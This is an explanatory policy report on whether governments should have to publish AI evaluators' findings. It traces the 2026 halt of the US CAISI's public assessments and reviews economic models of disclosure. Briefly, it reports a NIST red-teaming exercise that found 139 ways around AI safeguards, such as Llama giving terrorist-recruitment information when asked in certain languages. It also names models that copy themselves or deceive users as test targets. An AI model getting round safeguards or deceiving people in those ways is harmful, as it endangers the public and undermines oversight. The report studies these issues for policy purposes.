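# Mandatory publication of government AI evaluators' findings as a defence against suppression

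## How a government can suppress an evaluator's finding, and four ways to make that visible

A government AI evaluator is a body, usually inside a ministry or agency, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and reports what it finds. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. America's is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. An evaluator's main product is a finding, which is a stated result about a model, such as that it can carry out a given kind of cyberattack.

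The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two reasons for evaluating AI inside government. Developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and only governments can test for national-security dangers, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. The document also promises publicly accountable evaluations. These aims are in tension, because the sensitive knowledge that justifies testing inside government is also a reason to withhold the findings from the public.

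The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), compared CAISI with the US road safety agency, whose researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and then set national standards. CAISI also runs tests, but it cannot set binding standards, and officials above it decide whether the public sees the data.

Suppression means withholding, delaying or altering a finding because it is unwelcome. The definition depends on motive, so outsiders cannot identify suppression from a delay alone. An official might hold a report for a month to give banks time to patch their software, or to protect a company.

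### Why a government may prefer silence

The clearest motive for suppression comes from a pause threshold, a level of capability at which a developer has promised, or is legally required, to stop training or releasing a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI may therefore continue if its safeguards are good enough. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time. It judged that Astra, if suitably equipped, could discover previously unknown flaws and build working attacks on them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

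OpenAI's own people make that judgement. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review it, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The company can also change the threshold, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that it was already rewriting the framework in August.

If a government evaluator concludes that a model has crossed the Critical line but its developer has concluded that it hasn't, publishing the finding would press the developer, a leading domestic company, to halt while its rivals continue. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and two months later it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for industry-wide standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*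 (2026).

Governments care about that cost as well. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on testing, partly out of concern that it could hurt American companies competing with China, as CyberScoop reported in *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks both evaluating dangerous capabilities and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. CAISI's tasks therefore conflict, because a published finding that an American model is dangerous would give those governments an argument for regulating it.

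A government may want to suppress a favourable finding as well as an alarming one. If it dislikes a developer, it might withhold evidence that the company's model is no worse than its rivals'. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, raised a related worry in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, that an opaque testing process would let an administration use security as a pretext for blocking a model on political grounds.

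The motive to suppress a finding depends on what the finding can trigger. In mid-2026 nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had a legal duty to heed CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so a finding had an effect mainly by influencing the people who read it. By December three bills, one still a discussion draft, proposed letting the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Such a law would make findings matter more and give officials more reason to control them.

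### The path of one finding

Take an evaluator that wants to know whether a domestic developer's new model can break into well-defended computer systems.

An evaluator first needs access to the model. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and when NIST (2026) announced new ones in May, it noted that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions matter because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to try. A developer can prevent a finding by declining to provide the model, and an official can do so by dropping the agreement or steering the evaluator towards other models. The AI Safety Institute (2024) explained that it lacked the capacity to test every release, so it chose models by estimated risk, with proxies such as the computing power used in training. Whoever sets those criteria influences what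 the evaluator can find.

Evaluators then test the model using banks of questions, experts who try to break its safeguards, trials of how much it helps a novice, and tasks in which it acts on its own with software tools. The results depend on how much time the evaluators have. The executive order that Trump signed in June asks companies for voluntary access 30 days before release, while an earlier draft allowed up to 90. Testers with one month may miss an ability they would have found in three, which would weaken the finding even if nobody edited it.

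Next, someone has to put the scores into words. OpenAI's definition of Critical has several vague terms ("many", "well-protected", "guiding each step"). Imagine the model breaks into seven of ten hardened systems and needs a human hint on two of them. One drafter could write that the model meets the definition and another that it is approaching it, and both could defend their wording. Deliberate softening is hard to prove at this stage because honest evaluators hedge too. The AI Safety Institute, for example, described its own evaluations as preliminary and not comprehensive.

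The draft then goes up for clearance. In the United States it goes to the head of CAISI, NIST, the Commerce Department and possibly the White House, whose officials told CAISI in June 2026 to halt its public assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A clearance step exists even where everyone means well, because somebody has to check the draft for secrets. But an official who dislikes the draft can leave it unanswered, without rejecting it, until the developer has released the model and the finding has lost most of its use.

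The government chooses the form and date of release. It may publish the whole report, a summary, or a public part with a classified annex that only cleared readers can see. Some gap between finishing a report and releasing it is normal. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. If the model had been American and the gap nine weeks, an outsider could not have told whether the delay came from careful review or from reluctance to publish.

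The last stage is use, where officials can simply ignore a finding. In Transformer's account of the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome. A finding can still do some good without being made public. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, UK AISI's findings feed into its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Findings can also reach the public through developers. Transformer noted that the documents accompanying OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 models listed vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found. But the developer controls this disclosure, and in the pause case the developer has the most to lose.

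An official who interferes at clearance or release leaves evidence, because a draft exists and several people have read it, but one who interferes with access, scope or testing time may leave no document to leak, demand or investigate.

### Four devices

A publication duty is a legal requirement to make findings public by a set time. Much of its effect comes from the deadline, because outsiders can tell from a missed date that something is wrong even if they don't know what the report contains. If the duty covers only finished reports, an official can avoid publication by keeping a report in draft indefinitely. Counting the deadline from the end of testing prevents this.

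A direct report goes from the evaluator to the legislature without clearance by the minister or agency head. It can include material that a public report can't, because some legislators are allowed to read secrets. But those legislators must not repeat what they read, and they can respond only through the legislature's usual powers to ask questions, set budgets and pass laws.

An inspector general is an official inside a US government agency who investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general usually investigate after the fact, and their reports describe how officials handled a finding but may not include the finding itself.

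A published dissent is a disagreement by a member or staff expert that the body releases alongside its official conclusion, as a court publishes minority opinions. Of the four devices, it is the best suited to exposing softening, because a dissenter can tell readers that a superior changed "meets" to "approaches" and explain why they disagree.

| Device | Who learns what | When | Who can still block it |
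|---|---|---|---|
| Publication duty | The public learns the finding, or learns that it is overdue | By the legal deadline | Officials who classify or edit the text, or who rule that the duty does not cover it |
| Direct report | Legislators learn the finding, with its secret parts if they have clearance | When the evaluator sends it | Committee leaders who sit on it |
| Inspector general | The agency head and Congress learn how officials treated the finding | After an investigation | Officials who hold back records; a president who dismisses the inspector |
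| Published dissent | Readers of the official conclusion learn who disagreed and why | With the official conclusion | Anyone who can hold back the conclusion; a chief who discourages staff from dissenting |

### What a government can do in response

Suppose a legislature imposes a publication duty. The government then has four responses open to it, and can combine them.

A government can comply by publishing the finding and accepting the consequences. It can also classify the finding, either by moving the awkward part into a secret annex or by giving the testing to an agency that works in secret from the start. The draft order of May 2026 would have empowered the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to run classified evaluations of frontier models. CyberScoop's sources described the order as a way to get more robust testing, which is a good reason for it, but a publication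 duty limited to unclassified reports would not have covered the findings.

A government can also narrow an evaluator's scope, changing what it may test or measure so that unwelcome findings do not arise. Outsiders can spot narrowing only if they know what the evaluator was supposed to test. In September 2026 they did not know this for the American programme. CBS News reported, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the administration had finalized its voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it. Scope can also differ for innocent reasons. CAISI's remit names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" it should focus on, whereas UK AISI's first agenda also listed models that copy themselves or deceive people. Nothing in the American remit shows that anyone drew it up to avoid a finding, but a reader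 who saw only the published reports could not tell whether a gap was innocent or deliberate.

A government can also remove the people who do the testing or cut their funding. This is easiest where the evaluator has no statute of its own. Transformer reported in 2026 that CAISI's responsibilities had no basis in legislation, and argued that writing them into law would help insulate CAISI from political influence.

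The public tends to find out when a government classifies a finding or dismisses an evaluator, even if it doesn't learn what the evaluator found. It may not find out when a government narrows the scope of an evaluation, which removes the finding more thoroughly than secrecy does. If a publication duty mostly pushes governments from withholding findings to narrowing evaluations, the public could end up knowing less than before, even though every report is published on time. How often this happens is the main empirical question about these measures.

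### Protecting the finding, protecting the people

People who argue for publication often treat two claims as one. The first is that visibility protects the finding, so that it reaches outsiders in time and with its meaning intact. The second is that visibility protects the evaluators, so that they keep their jobs, their budget and their access to the next model.

Findings and evaluators can be protected separately. A leak protects a finding but may well end the leaker's career, while an institute whose reports never leave the ministry may have very secure staff. Publication could protect evaluators because dismissing one the week after an alarming report looks like retaliation, and ministers would rather avoid the headline. But ministers also learn exactly whom to blame, and although they can no longer gain from silence on that report, they can on the next. Reasoning alone can't settle which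 effect is larger. The answer matters for findings as well as careers, because a duty to publish does little good once nobody is left to run the tests.

### Good reasons to withhold

Some secrecy is justified, and a sensible duty to publish has to allow for it. The most obvious reason is security, because a full account of how a model broke into a system also shows others how to do it. In a review of its first year, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) said it could not release all its results because some material was sensitive. It had earlier given a separate reason for keeping its methods confidential, which was to prevent manipulation. A developer that knows the exact test can prepare a model for it. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI still described its work as too sensitive to publish the full scope of its methods and objectives.

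Trade secrets are another ground for withholding a finding, since testers may learn how a company built its model and its safeguards. A government may also want to keep developers cooperating. Where access is voluntary, a developer that expects embarrassment can stop sharing its models, or share only the version with every safeguard switched on.

Hazard, test security and trade secrets mostly justify withholding details such as the exploit, the question set and the company's design. They seldom justify withholding the conclusion that a model crossed a threshold, except for a limited time while defenders repair what it can attack. The cooperation argument does apply to the conclusion, because the conclusion is what would hurt the developer. There is some evidence against that argument. Hindustan Times reported that companies including OpenAI had talked to administration officials about the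 importance of preserving CAISI's power, at a time when the centre had been publishing assessments. This evidence is limited, because none of those companies was then facing a published finding that would have stopped its leading model.

### What kinds of evidence exist

There is little direct evidence about AI evaluators, so most of what we can learn comes from outside AI evaluation. The closest case is CAISI's experience in 2026, but it is a single recent episode, and parts of the account rely on anonymous officials.

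Formal models can show how officials who must publish would respond to particular incentives, but not how common those incentives are. Laboratory and field experiments can isolate cause and effect, such as whether people vote differently when others can see their vote, though the stakes are usually much lower than in a decision to halt a national champion. Statistical studies of real bodies that had to start publishing cover officials whose careers were at stake and who faced real pressure, but other things often changed at the same time, which makes it harder to tell what publication caused.

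Case histories can trace a sequence of events, such as officials classifying a measure they used to publish, or a government dismissing an evaluator soon after a report. They show that such responses happen but not how often, because a dismissal makes news and an uneventful publication does not. Records of inspectors general and of direct reports to legislatures show how existing channels work under strain. Surveys of government scientists and of staff who filed dissents reach the people whom visibility is supposed to protect, including those who stayed silent. However, the answers are self-reported, and people with the strongest grievances may be the most likely to reply. The texts of AI laws and bills specify what evaluators and developers must disclose, but not whether anyone will enforce those requirements.

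## What happened when the US AI testing centre stopped publishing

In June 2026 the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. This is the closest known case to a government suppressing the work of its own AI evaluator, though nobody has shown that officials wanted to hide a particular finding.

CAISI's parent, NIST, had already left one awkward study unpublished. In October 2024, NIST and the company Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where about 40 researchers spent two days trying to make AI systems misbehave. The targets included Meta's Llama model and an avatar generator from Synthesia. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for instance, gave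 out information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

NIST finished a report on the exercise but never released it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the agency held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, the agency didn't need an order to withhold the report, because it guessed what the new administration would dislike. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too, so the reluctance may predate the change of government. The story reached the press at least nine months after the exercise.

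### What CAISI had published before the halt

The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), a short online digest of the June story, reported that the centre had already published more than 40 evaluations. NIST's own list of the centre's news, as it stood on 4 June, does not support that figure. It has 21 entries going back to 2024, most of which announce guidelines, agreements or meetings. Only four present evaluations of particular companies' models. Two cover tests the centre ran jointly with UK AISI in late 2024 on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other two cover models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

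Even if the list omits a few items, the published total is far below 40. That figure may count evaluations that CAISI carried out, most of which it never released. In that case, the public was already missing most of the centre's findings before anyone told it to stop publishing. Nothing had required it to publish more. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their models but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

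After the centre was renamed CAISI in June 2025, the list includes evaluations of only one company's models, those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. An American government has good reason to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese models. So although CAISI published some evaluations, it had little record of publishing findings that its own government would rather not see.

### The record from April to November 2026

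In April the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, and the White House forced him out after four days. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried. Burns had no time to publish anything, so the White House can't have been punishing him for a finding.

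On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security testing before release. The page disappeared within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that an error message replaced the announcement and that the link later redirected to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House replied when Reuters asked why. The Journal's sources later attributed the deletion to White House officials, who wanted the notice down while they completed an executive order on AI security.

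Trump signed that order on 2 June. A week later the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models internally.

Soon after CAISI stopped publishing, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a directive to Anthropic on 12 June. It led the company to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a pro-democracy group. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but nobody outside government could check whether the results supported the decision.

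CAISI published at least one assessment after the reported halt, on China's GLM-5.2, on 17 July. Either the halt had an exception or somebody lifted it for that report. Three days later, it was confirmed that Chris Fall, Burns's successor, had resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

By 8 November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. It still had no permanent head, and NIST's director was filling in. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials there could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought a closer connection to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

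### Executive Order 14409

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention CAISI or contain any instruction to stop publishing. Officials carrying out the order imposed the halt, so there was no legal text to challenge, and officials could extend or lift the halt without telling the public.

Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to build a new testing system: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. They had to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, but Commerce no longer led the work that CAISI had been doing.

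Their main task was to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", which the order does not define. Crossing it has no automatic legal consequence, because Section 3 rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. But the directive to Anthropic came ten days later, under export-control powers, so a developer could not assume that a bad result would have no consequences.

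The order is unclear about who decides whether to share the results. The agencies are to run the benchmarking, "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The next sentence begins, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". On one reading, the determination is the ruling that a model has reached the threshold, and nobody in particular controls sharing. On another, it includes the judgement of when sharing is appropriate, which would give the head of a signals intelligence agency control over the results. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took the second reading in a letter to the White House. The wording slightly favours the first, since the order uses "determine" for the threshold. On either reading, the order names only developers and researchers as recipients and requires no report to the public or to Congress.

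The order is also narrower than CAISI's remit, which includes biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks. CAISI could keep testing for biological and chemical dangers, but a government that relied only on the new process would have no benchmark for them. The Congressional Research Service also saw a risk of gaps within cybersecurity if officials set narrow criteria for covered models.

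### The framework that officials finished and kept

The same section of the order called for a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model before everyone else. Officials met the 1 August deadline for designing the framework, but the order set no date for publishing it. Two days after the deadline, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete and unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

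Protect Democracy alleges that the administration did share the framework with selected AI companies. This is a plaintiff's claim, but the companies could hardly have taken part without knowing the terms. CBS News noted in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even say whether one had happened. OpenAI's submission of Astra became public only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview, calling the process "productive".

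Protect Democracy asked for the framework, except for the classified benchmarks and thresholds, on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, reviewed the pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) and found little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions.

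On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Officials withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total, and claimed they could not release even part of any of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a small website that links to the government's letter. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal, which came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

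The government's index of the withheld records lists the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, under three exemptions. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and other privileged material, Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 1 protects classified information. The use of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. The index does not show whether officials classified it later, the official was wrong, or only a few lines are classified. If only a few lines are classified, one would expect officials to release the rest.

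In this case, officials turned to secrecy when someone had a legal right to ask. The evidence is limited because the records describe how testing works and contain no findings about any model. Still, it suggests that any realistic publication duty, which would exempt classified material, depends heavily on who decides what to classify.

### Who objected

The objections came from both parties and from industry. On 26 June Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, asking them to let CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and proposed that CAISI and the NSA work together. As an example of what publication had achieved, he cited the DeepSeek evaluations of September 2025 and May 2026, which he thought had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He did not raise the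 harder question of whether CAISI should publish an equally damaging result about an American company.

Five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August, but mainly about the government's power to restrict access to models. According to MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, they asked for an unclassified account of the policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and argued that a "black-box" process would push customers towards Chinese models. The Associated Press reported that Congress also asked about the missing CAISI reports in August, but did not name who asked.

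OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and duties in a policy blueprint released in early June, around the time of the halt. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters that the centre was capable of sophisticated testing. At a House hearing in late July, even Kratsios said that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill to write the centre into law was moving through the House at the time. CAISI had still not resumed regular publication by November.

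### How good the evidence is

Much of the story comes from people who would not give their names.

| Event | Who vouches for it | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| NIST withholds its red-teaming report | Unnamed people who spoke to WIRED | NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment |
| White House removes Burns, April | Several outlets report the removal; unnamed officials supply the motive | No public explanation in these accounts |
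| Commerce deletes the testing notice, May | Reuters checked the page; unnamed people say who ordered it | No reply to Reuters |
| Officials tell CAISI to stop public assessments, June | Unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal | A statement that neither confirmed nor denied it |
| Officials ask staff to report to a White House office, autumn | Two unnamed former officials | No answer to specific questions |

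The report of a June halt looks more reliable than its sourcing suggests, because the White House did not deny it when given the chance and the centre did stop publishing. But it has fewer independent sources than it appears to. Budd's letter cites the Journal's article, and The Standing's digest appeared on the same day and gives the same account. The Associated Press did its own reporting five months later and confirmed that publication had stopped, but not who had ordered it.

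### Security, rivalry or protection of industry

Security is the explanation closest to the administration's own language. Anthropic's Mythos had shown that a model could carry out serious cyberattacks, which is a reason to withhold some results. But security does not explain the deletion of the notice, which contained no results. It also fits poorly with a halt on all assessments, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them. Officials could have published their conclusions and withheld their methods, as the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, did in November when it reported its own tests of four chatbots (MeriTalk, *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, 2026). If the halt was meant to last only until the order was in place, it should have ended in August.

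A contest between agencies explains more of the record. The Journal's sources said that some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluation, and that others were upset with him because the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. A national security memorandum from the same week discussed AI threats and left CAISI out. By Transformer's account, CAISI played only a peripheral part in the export-control decision. The later request that its staff report to the White House is what one would expect if the aim was control. Kratsios's support for more funding also fits, since it suggests that the White House was divided about the centre. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST announced a new public platform for grading AI models on 27 July, which fits too, because nobody had stopped NIST from talking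 about evaluation in general. The weakness of this explanation is that its sources seem to have been losing a bureaucratic fight, and people in that position tend to describe events in those terms.

Protecting industry is the motive that would matter most for a pause threshold, and the evidence for it is mixed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. The only assessment known to have appeared after the halt was of a Chinese model, as one would expect if officials wanted to spare American ones. On the other hand, CAISI's recent publications had made American developers look good by comparison, so stopping them deprived the industry of something useful, and OpenAI lobbied to keep the centre strong. OpenAI may have preferred a familiar civilian tester to an unfamiliar intelligence agency, but its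 support still counts against the idea that the halt was a favour to the companies.

On balance, rivalry between agencies is the best single explanation, though all three could easily have worked together. An official who wanted control could also sincerely believe the security case and be glad to avoid trouble with developers. Evidence that somebody stopped a finished assessment of an American model would shift the balance. None has surfaced, but that is hard to interpret during a general halt, because CAISI's staff may never have drafted reports they knew they could not release.

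A halt on all reports is also harder to classify as suppression, because it stops unwelcome findings along with welcome ones without any official having to read a result, dislike it and hold it back. Investigators looking for such a decision would find none.

### What Britain publishes by choice

UK AISI has no statutory duty to publish either, but it has continued to publish. It produces its own Frontier AI Trends Report, and its work also appears in the documents that accompany developers' models. Transformer pointed out that the documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. UK AISI has more staff and, depending on the count, six to eight times CAISI's budget, which partly explains the difference.

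The British institute also has an easier political position. Most of the leading developers it tests are American, so a damaging finding would seldom threaten a British company. The obvious exception is Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but based in London. British ministers have had few occasions to regret a publication, so their tolerance so far is weak evidence of what they would do if a finding threatened an important domestic employer.

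The arrangement leaves the same opening that the White House used. Ministers could tell the institute to publish less, and because it has no publication deadlines, outsiders might take months to notice. Its senior staff are also close to government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is the prime minister's AI adviser, which gives the institute influence but may also make an informal request harder to refuse.

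A second evaluator abroad offers some protection. American officials can order CAISI not to publish, but they have no such authority over a British institute that has tested the same model. This works only while developers keep giving both countries access.

### What one case can show

CAISI had no duty to publish in 2026, but the halt still became public within about a week of Trump signing the order. Reuters spotted the deleted notice about as quickly. The unpublished NIST study took at least nine months to surface, probably because few people were waiting for a report on a two-day exercise, whereas by June 2026 CAISI had supporters at large companies and in Congress, and sympathetic officials who were willing to talk to a newspaper. A publication duty would be most useful when few people are waiting for the findings and nobody inside is prepared to leak them.

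The press revealed the halt but none of the centre's findings. Nobody outside government knows what CAISI concluded about Mythos, or whether it has reached a conclusion about Astra. The press coverage did not reverse the decision either. A Republican senator and the country's best-known AI company objected within weeks, but five months later the centre had still published nothing except the one assessment in July. A legal duty to publish might have given those objectors something to enforce. But the plaintiffs in the suit over the framework, the closest test of a legal right to information, had received almost nothing by the end of October.

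The case is least informative about whether publishing endangers evaluators. The White House removed Burns before he could publish, and Fall resigned about six weeks after the reported halt, for reasons that remain unclear. Evidence on that question has to come from bodies that published unwelcome findings and then faced the reaction.

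## Models of what officials do when findings must be published

The White House halted CAISI's assessments when no law required the centre to publish them, so the episode cannot show how officials would behave under a publication duty. Economists have studied a similar problem since about 1980, usually that of a seller who knows something about a product that the buyer doesn't and must decide how much to disclose. A government that holds an evaluator's finding is in much the same position. The public or the legislature is the buyer, and the hidden defect is a dangerous ability in a domestic developer's model. The comparison is imperfect, partly because a government can rewrite the disclosure rules that bind it, which a seller usually can't do.

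### When silence gives the finding away

The best-known result in this literature, which economists call unravelling, is that a seller may gain nothing by keeping quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague but can't lie. If he says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying so. If he promises at least six, they should assume exactly six, because with seven he would have promised seven. Buyers pay only for the lowest number consistent with what he says, so he does best by giving the exact number.

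Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in a game between a salesman and a buyer, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He thought similar games could describe a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator.

Suppose everyone knows that CAISI has finished testing an American model for cyberattacks, and the government publishes nothing. Officials would have released a reassuring result. They would also have released a mildly worrying one, to keep the public from assuming it was terrible. The public should therefore conclude that the result was terrible. If people reasoned this way, a duty to publish would add little, because they could already infer roughly what the evaluators found.

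The proofs need strong assumptions, including that disclosure costs little and that the audience can check what is disclosed. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can even verify the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Grossman noted that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and he told readers to "view this policy conclusion with extreme caution". Publishing a finding about cyberattacks may help attackers, so officials might also stay silent because they are being careful. The proofs also assume that the audience is suspicious enough of silence, but people in laboratory experiments often aren't.

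Grossman saw some use for a disclosure law where the buyer doesn't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. Legislators are often in that position. One who has never heard that a model might copy itself onto other computers will infer nothing from an evaluator's silence about it. But Grossman warned that sellers who fear lawsuits over anything they left out will disclose so much that buyers may learn little from it. A government could likewise comply with a publication duty by releasing a report so long that readers miss the important finding.

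Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then reports his most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the weakest one reported. An official summary of a long evaluation works in a similar way. If it reports three good results from twelve tests, readers can be suspicious of the other nine only if they know that the evaluators ran them.

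### When nobody knows whether a finding exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price. The more relevant one here is that investors may not know whether the manager has any information. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, restated the argument using a seller who only sometimes learns what his asset is worth. A seller with bad news can stay silent because buyers cannot tell him apart from one who has learned nothing.

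Some invented numbers show how much this protects officials. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that they hold a danger score for a model, and any score from 0 to 10 is equally likely. They want the public to think the model is as safe as possible, so they publish a score only if it is lower than what the public would guess from their silence. That guess settles at about 5.9, so officials hide the worst 41 per cent of the scores they hold. In about 70 per cent of the cases where the public hears nothing, there is no score to hide, so it is hard to accuse anyone of suppression. If the chance that officials hold a score rises to 90 per cent, the guess rises to about 7.6 and they hide only the worst quarter. If the public is certain that a score exists, unravelling returns.

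By this reasoning, telling the public that a test has taken place has much of the same effect as publishing the result. Officials are safest staying silent in cases like Astra's, where outsiders don't know whether CAISI has reached a conclusion.

Punishing concealment can make it more common. Dye's 2015 draft added an investigator who sometimes catches the seller concealing information, in which case the seller pays the buyer damages in proportion to the overpayment. Over a wide range of assumptions, heavier damages made the seller disclose less often. The published version, Dye (2017), reports that a higher chance of getting caught has the same effect. This is probably because a buyer who expects compensation will pay more for an asset the seller says nothing about, which makes silence more profitable. The effect probably does not carry over to governments, because the public gets no compensation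 when a government suppresses a finding.

The effect found in *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) may apply better to governments. In its model, firms that risk being sued for hiding bad news also disclose less good news. A government punished only for hiding dangerous findings might likewise stop announcing reassuring ones. The public would then have to treat silence as reassurance, which is reasonable only if the punishment is reliable.

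### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

In Dye's model the seller gets his information by chance, but a government chooses whether to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found what they called a paradox: a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When testing is free and disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that the seller has tested, because he could always hide a bad result. They therefore take silence to mean that he is hiding one, and he has to disclose. But when a law requires disclosure and everyone obeys it, buyers take silence to mean that he never tested, and they treat his product as average. A publication duty that was obeyed would similarly make "we have not tested for that" a believable and convenient answer from a government.

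*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms for which testing is costly. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests can announce a good result and withhold a bad one. Mandatory disclosure removes that choice, which makes testing less valuable to firms, so fewer of them test. The public sees every finding, but there are fewer findings to see, and either rule can leave society better off.

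Polinsky and Shavell add that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, a duty to disclose would be the better rule and would not deter testing. In practice, rules about testing cover only part of the risk. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. They require mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not longer, and do not require them to test how toxic the smoke is. An AI law that required tests for cyberattacks could similarly leave out tests for whether models deceive their users.

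Polinsky and Shavell credit Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) with the earlier observation that people have more incentive to gather information when they needn't disclose it. But Shavell found it desirable to require disclosure from sellers, who otherwise gather too much information. According to a Harvard Law School summary, they do so because they can use a good result to raise the price and ignore a bad one. Buyers, however, may need the freedom to stay silent if they are to gather useful information, he found.

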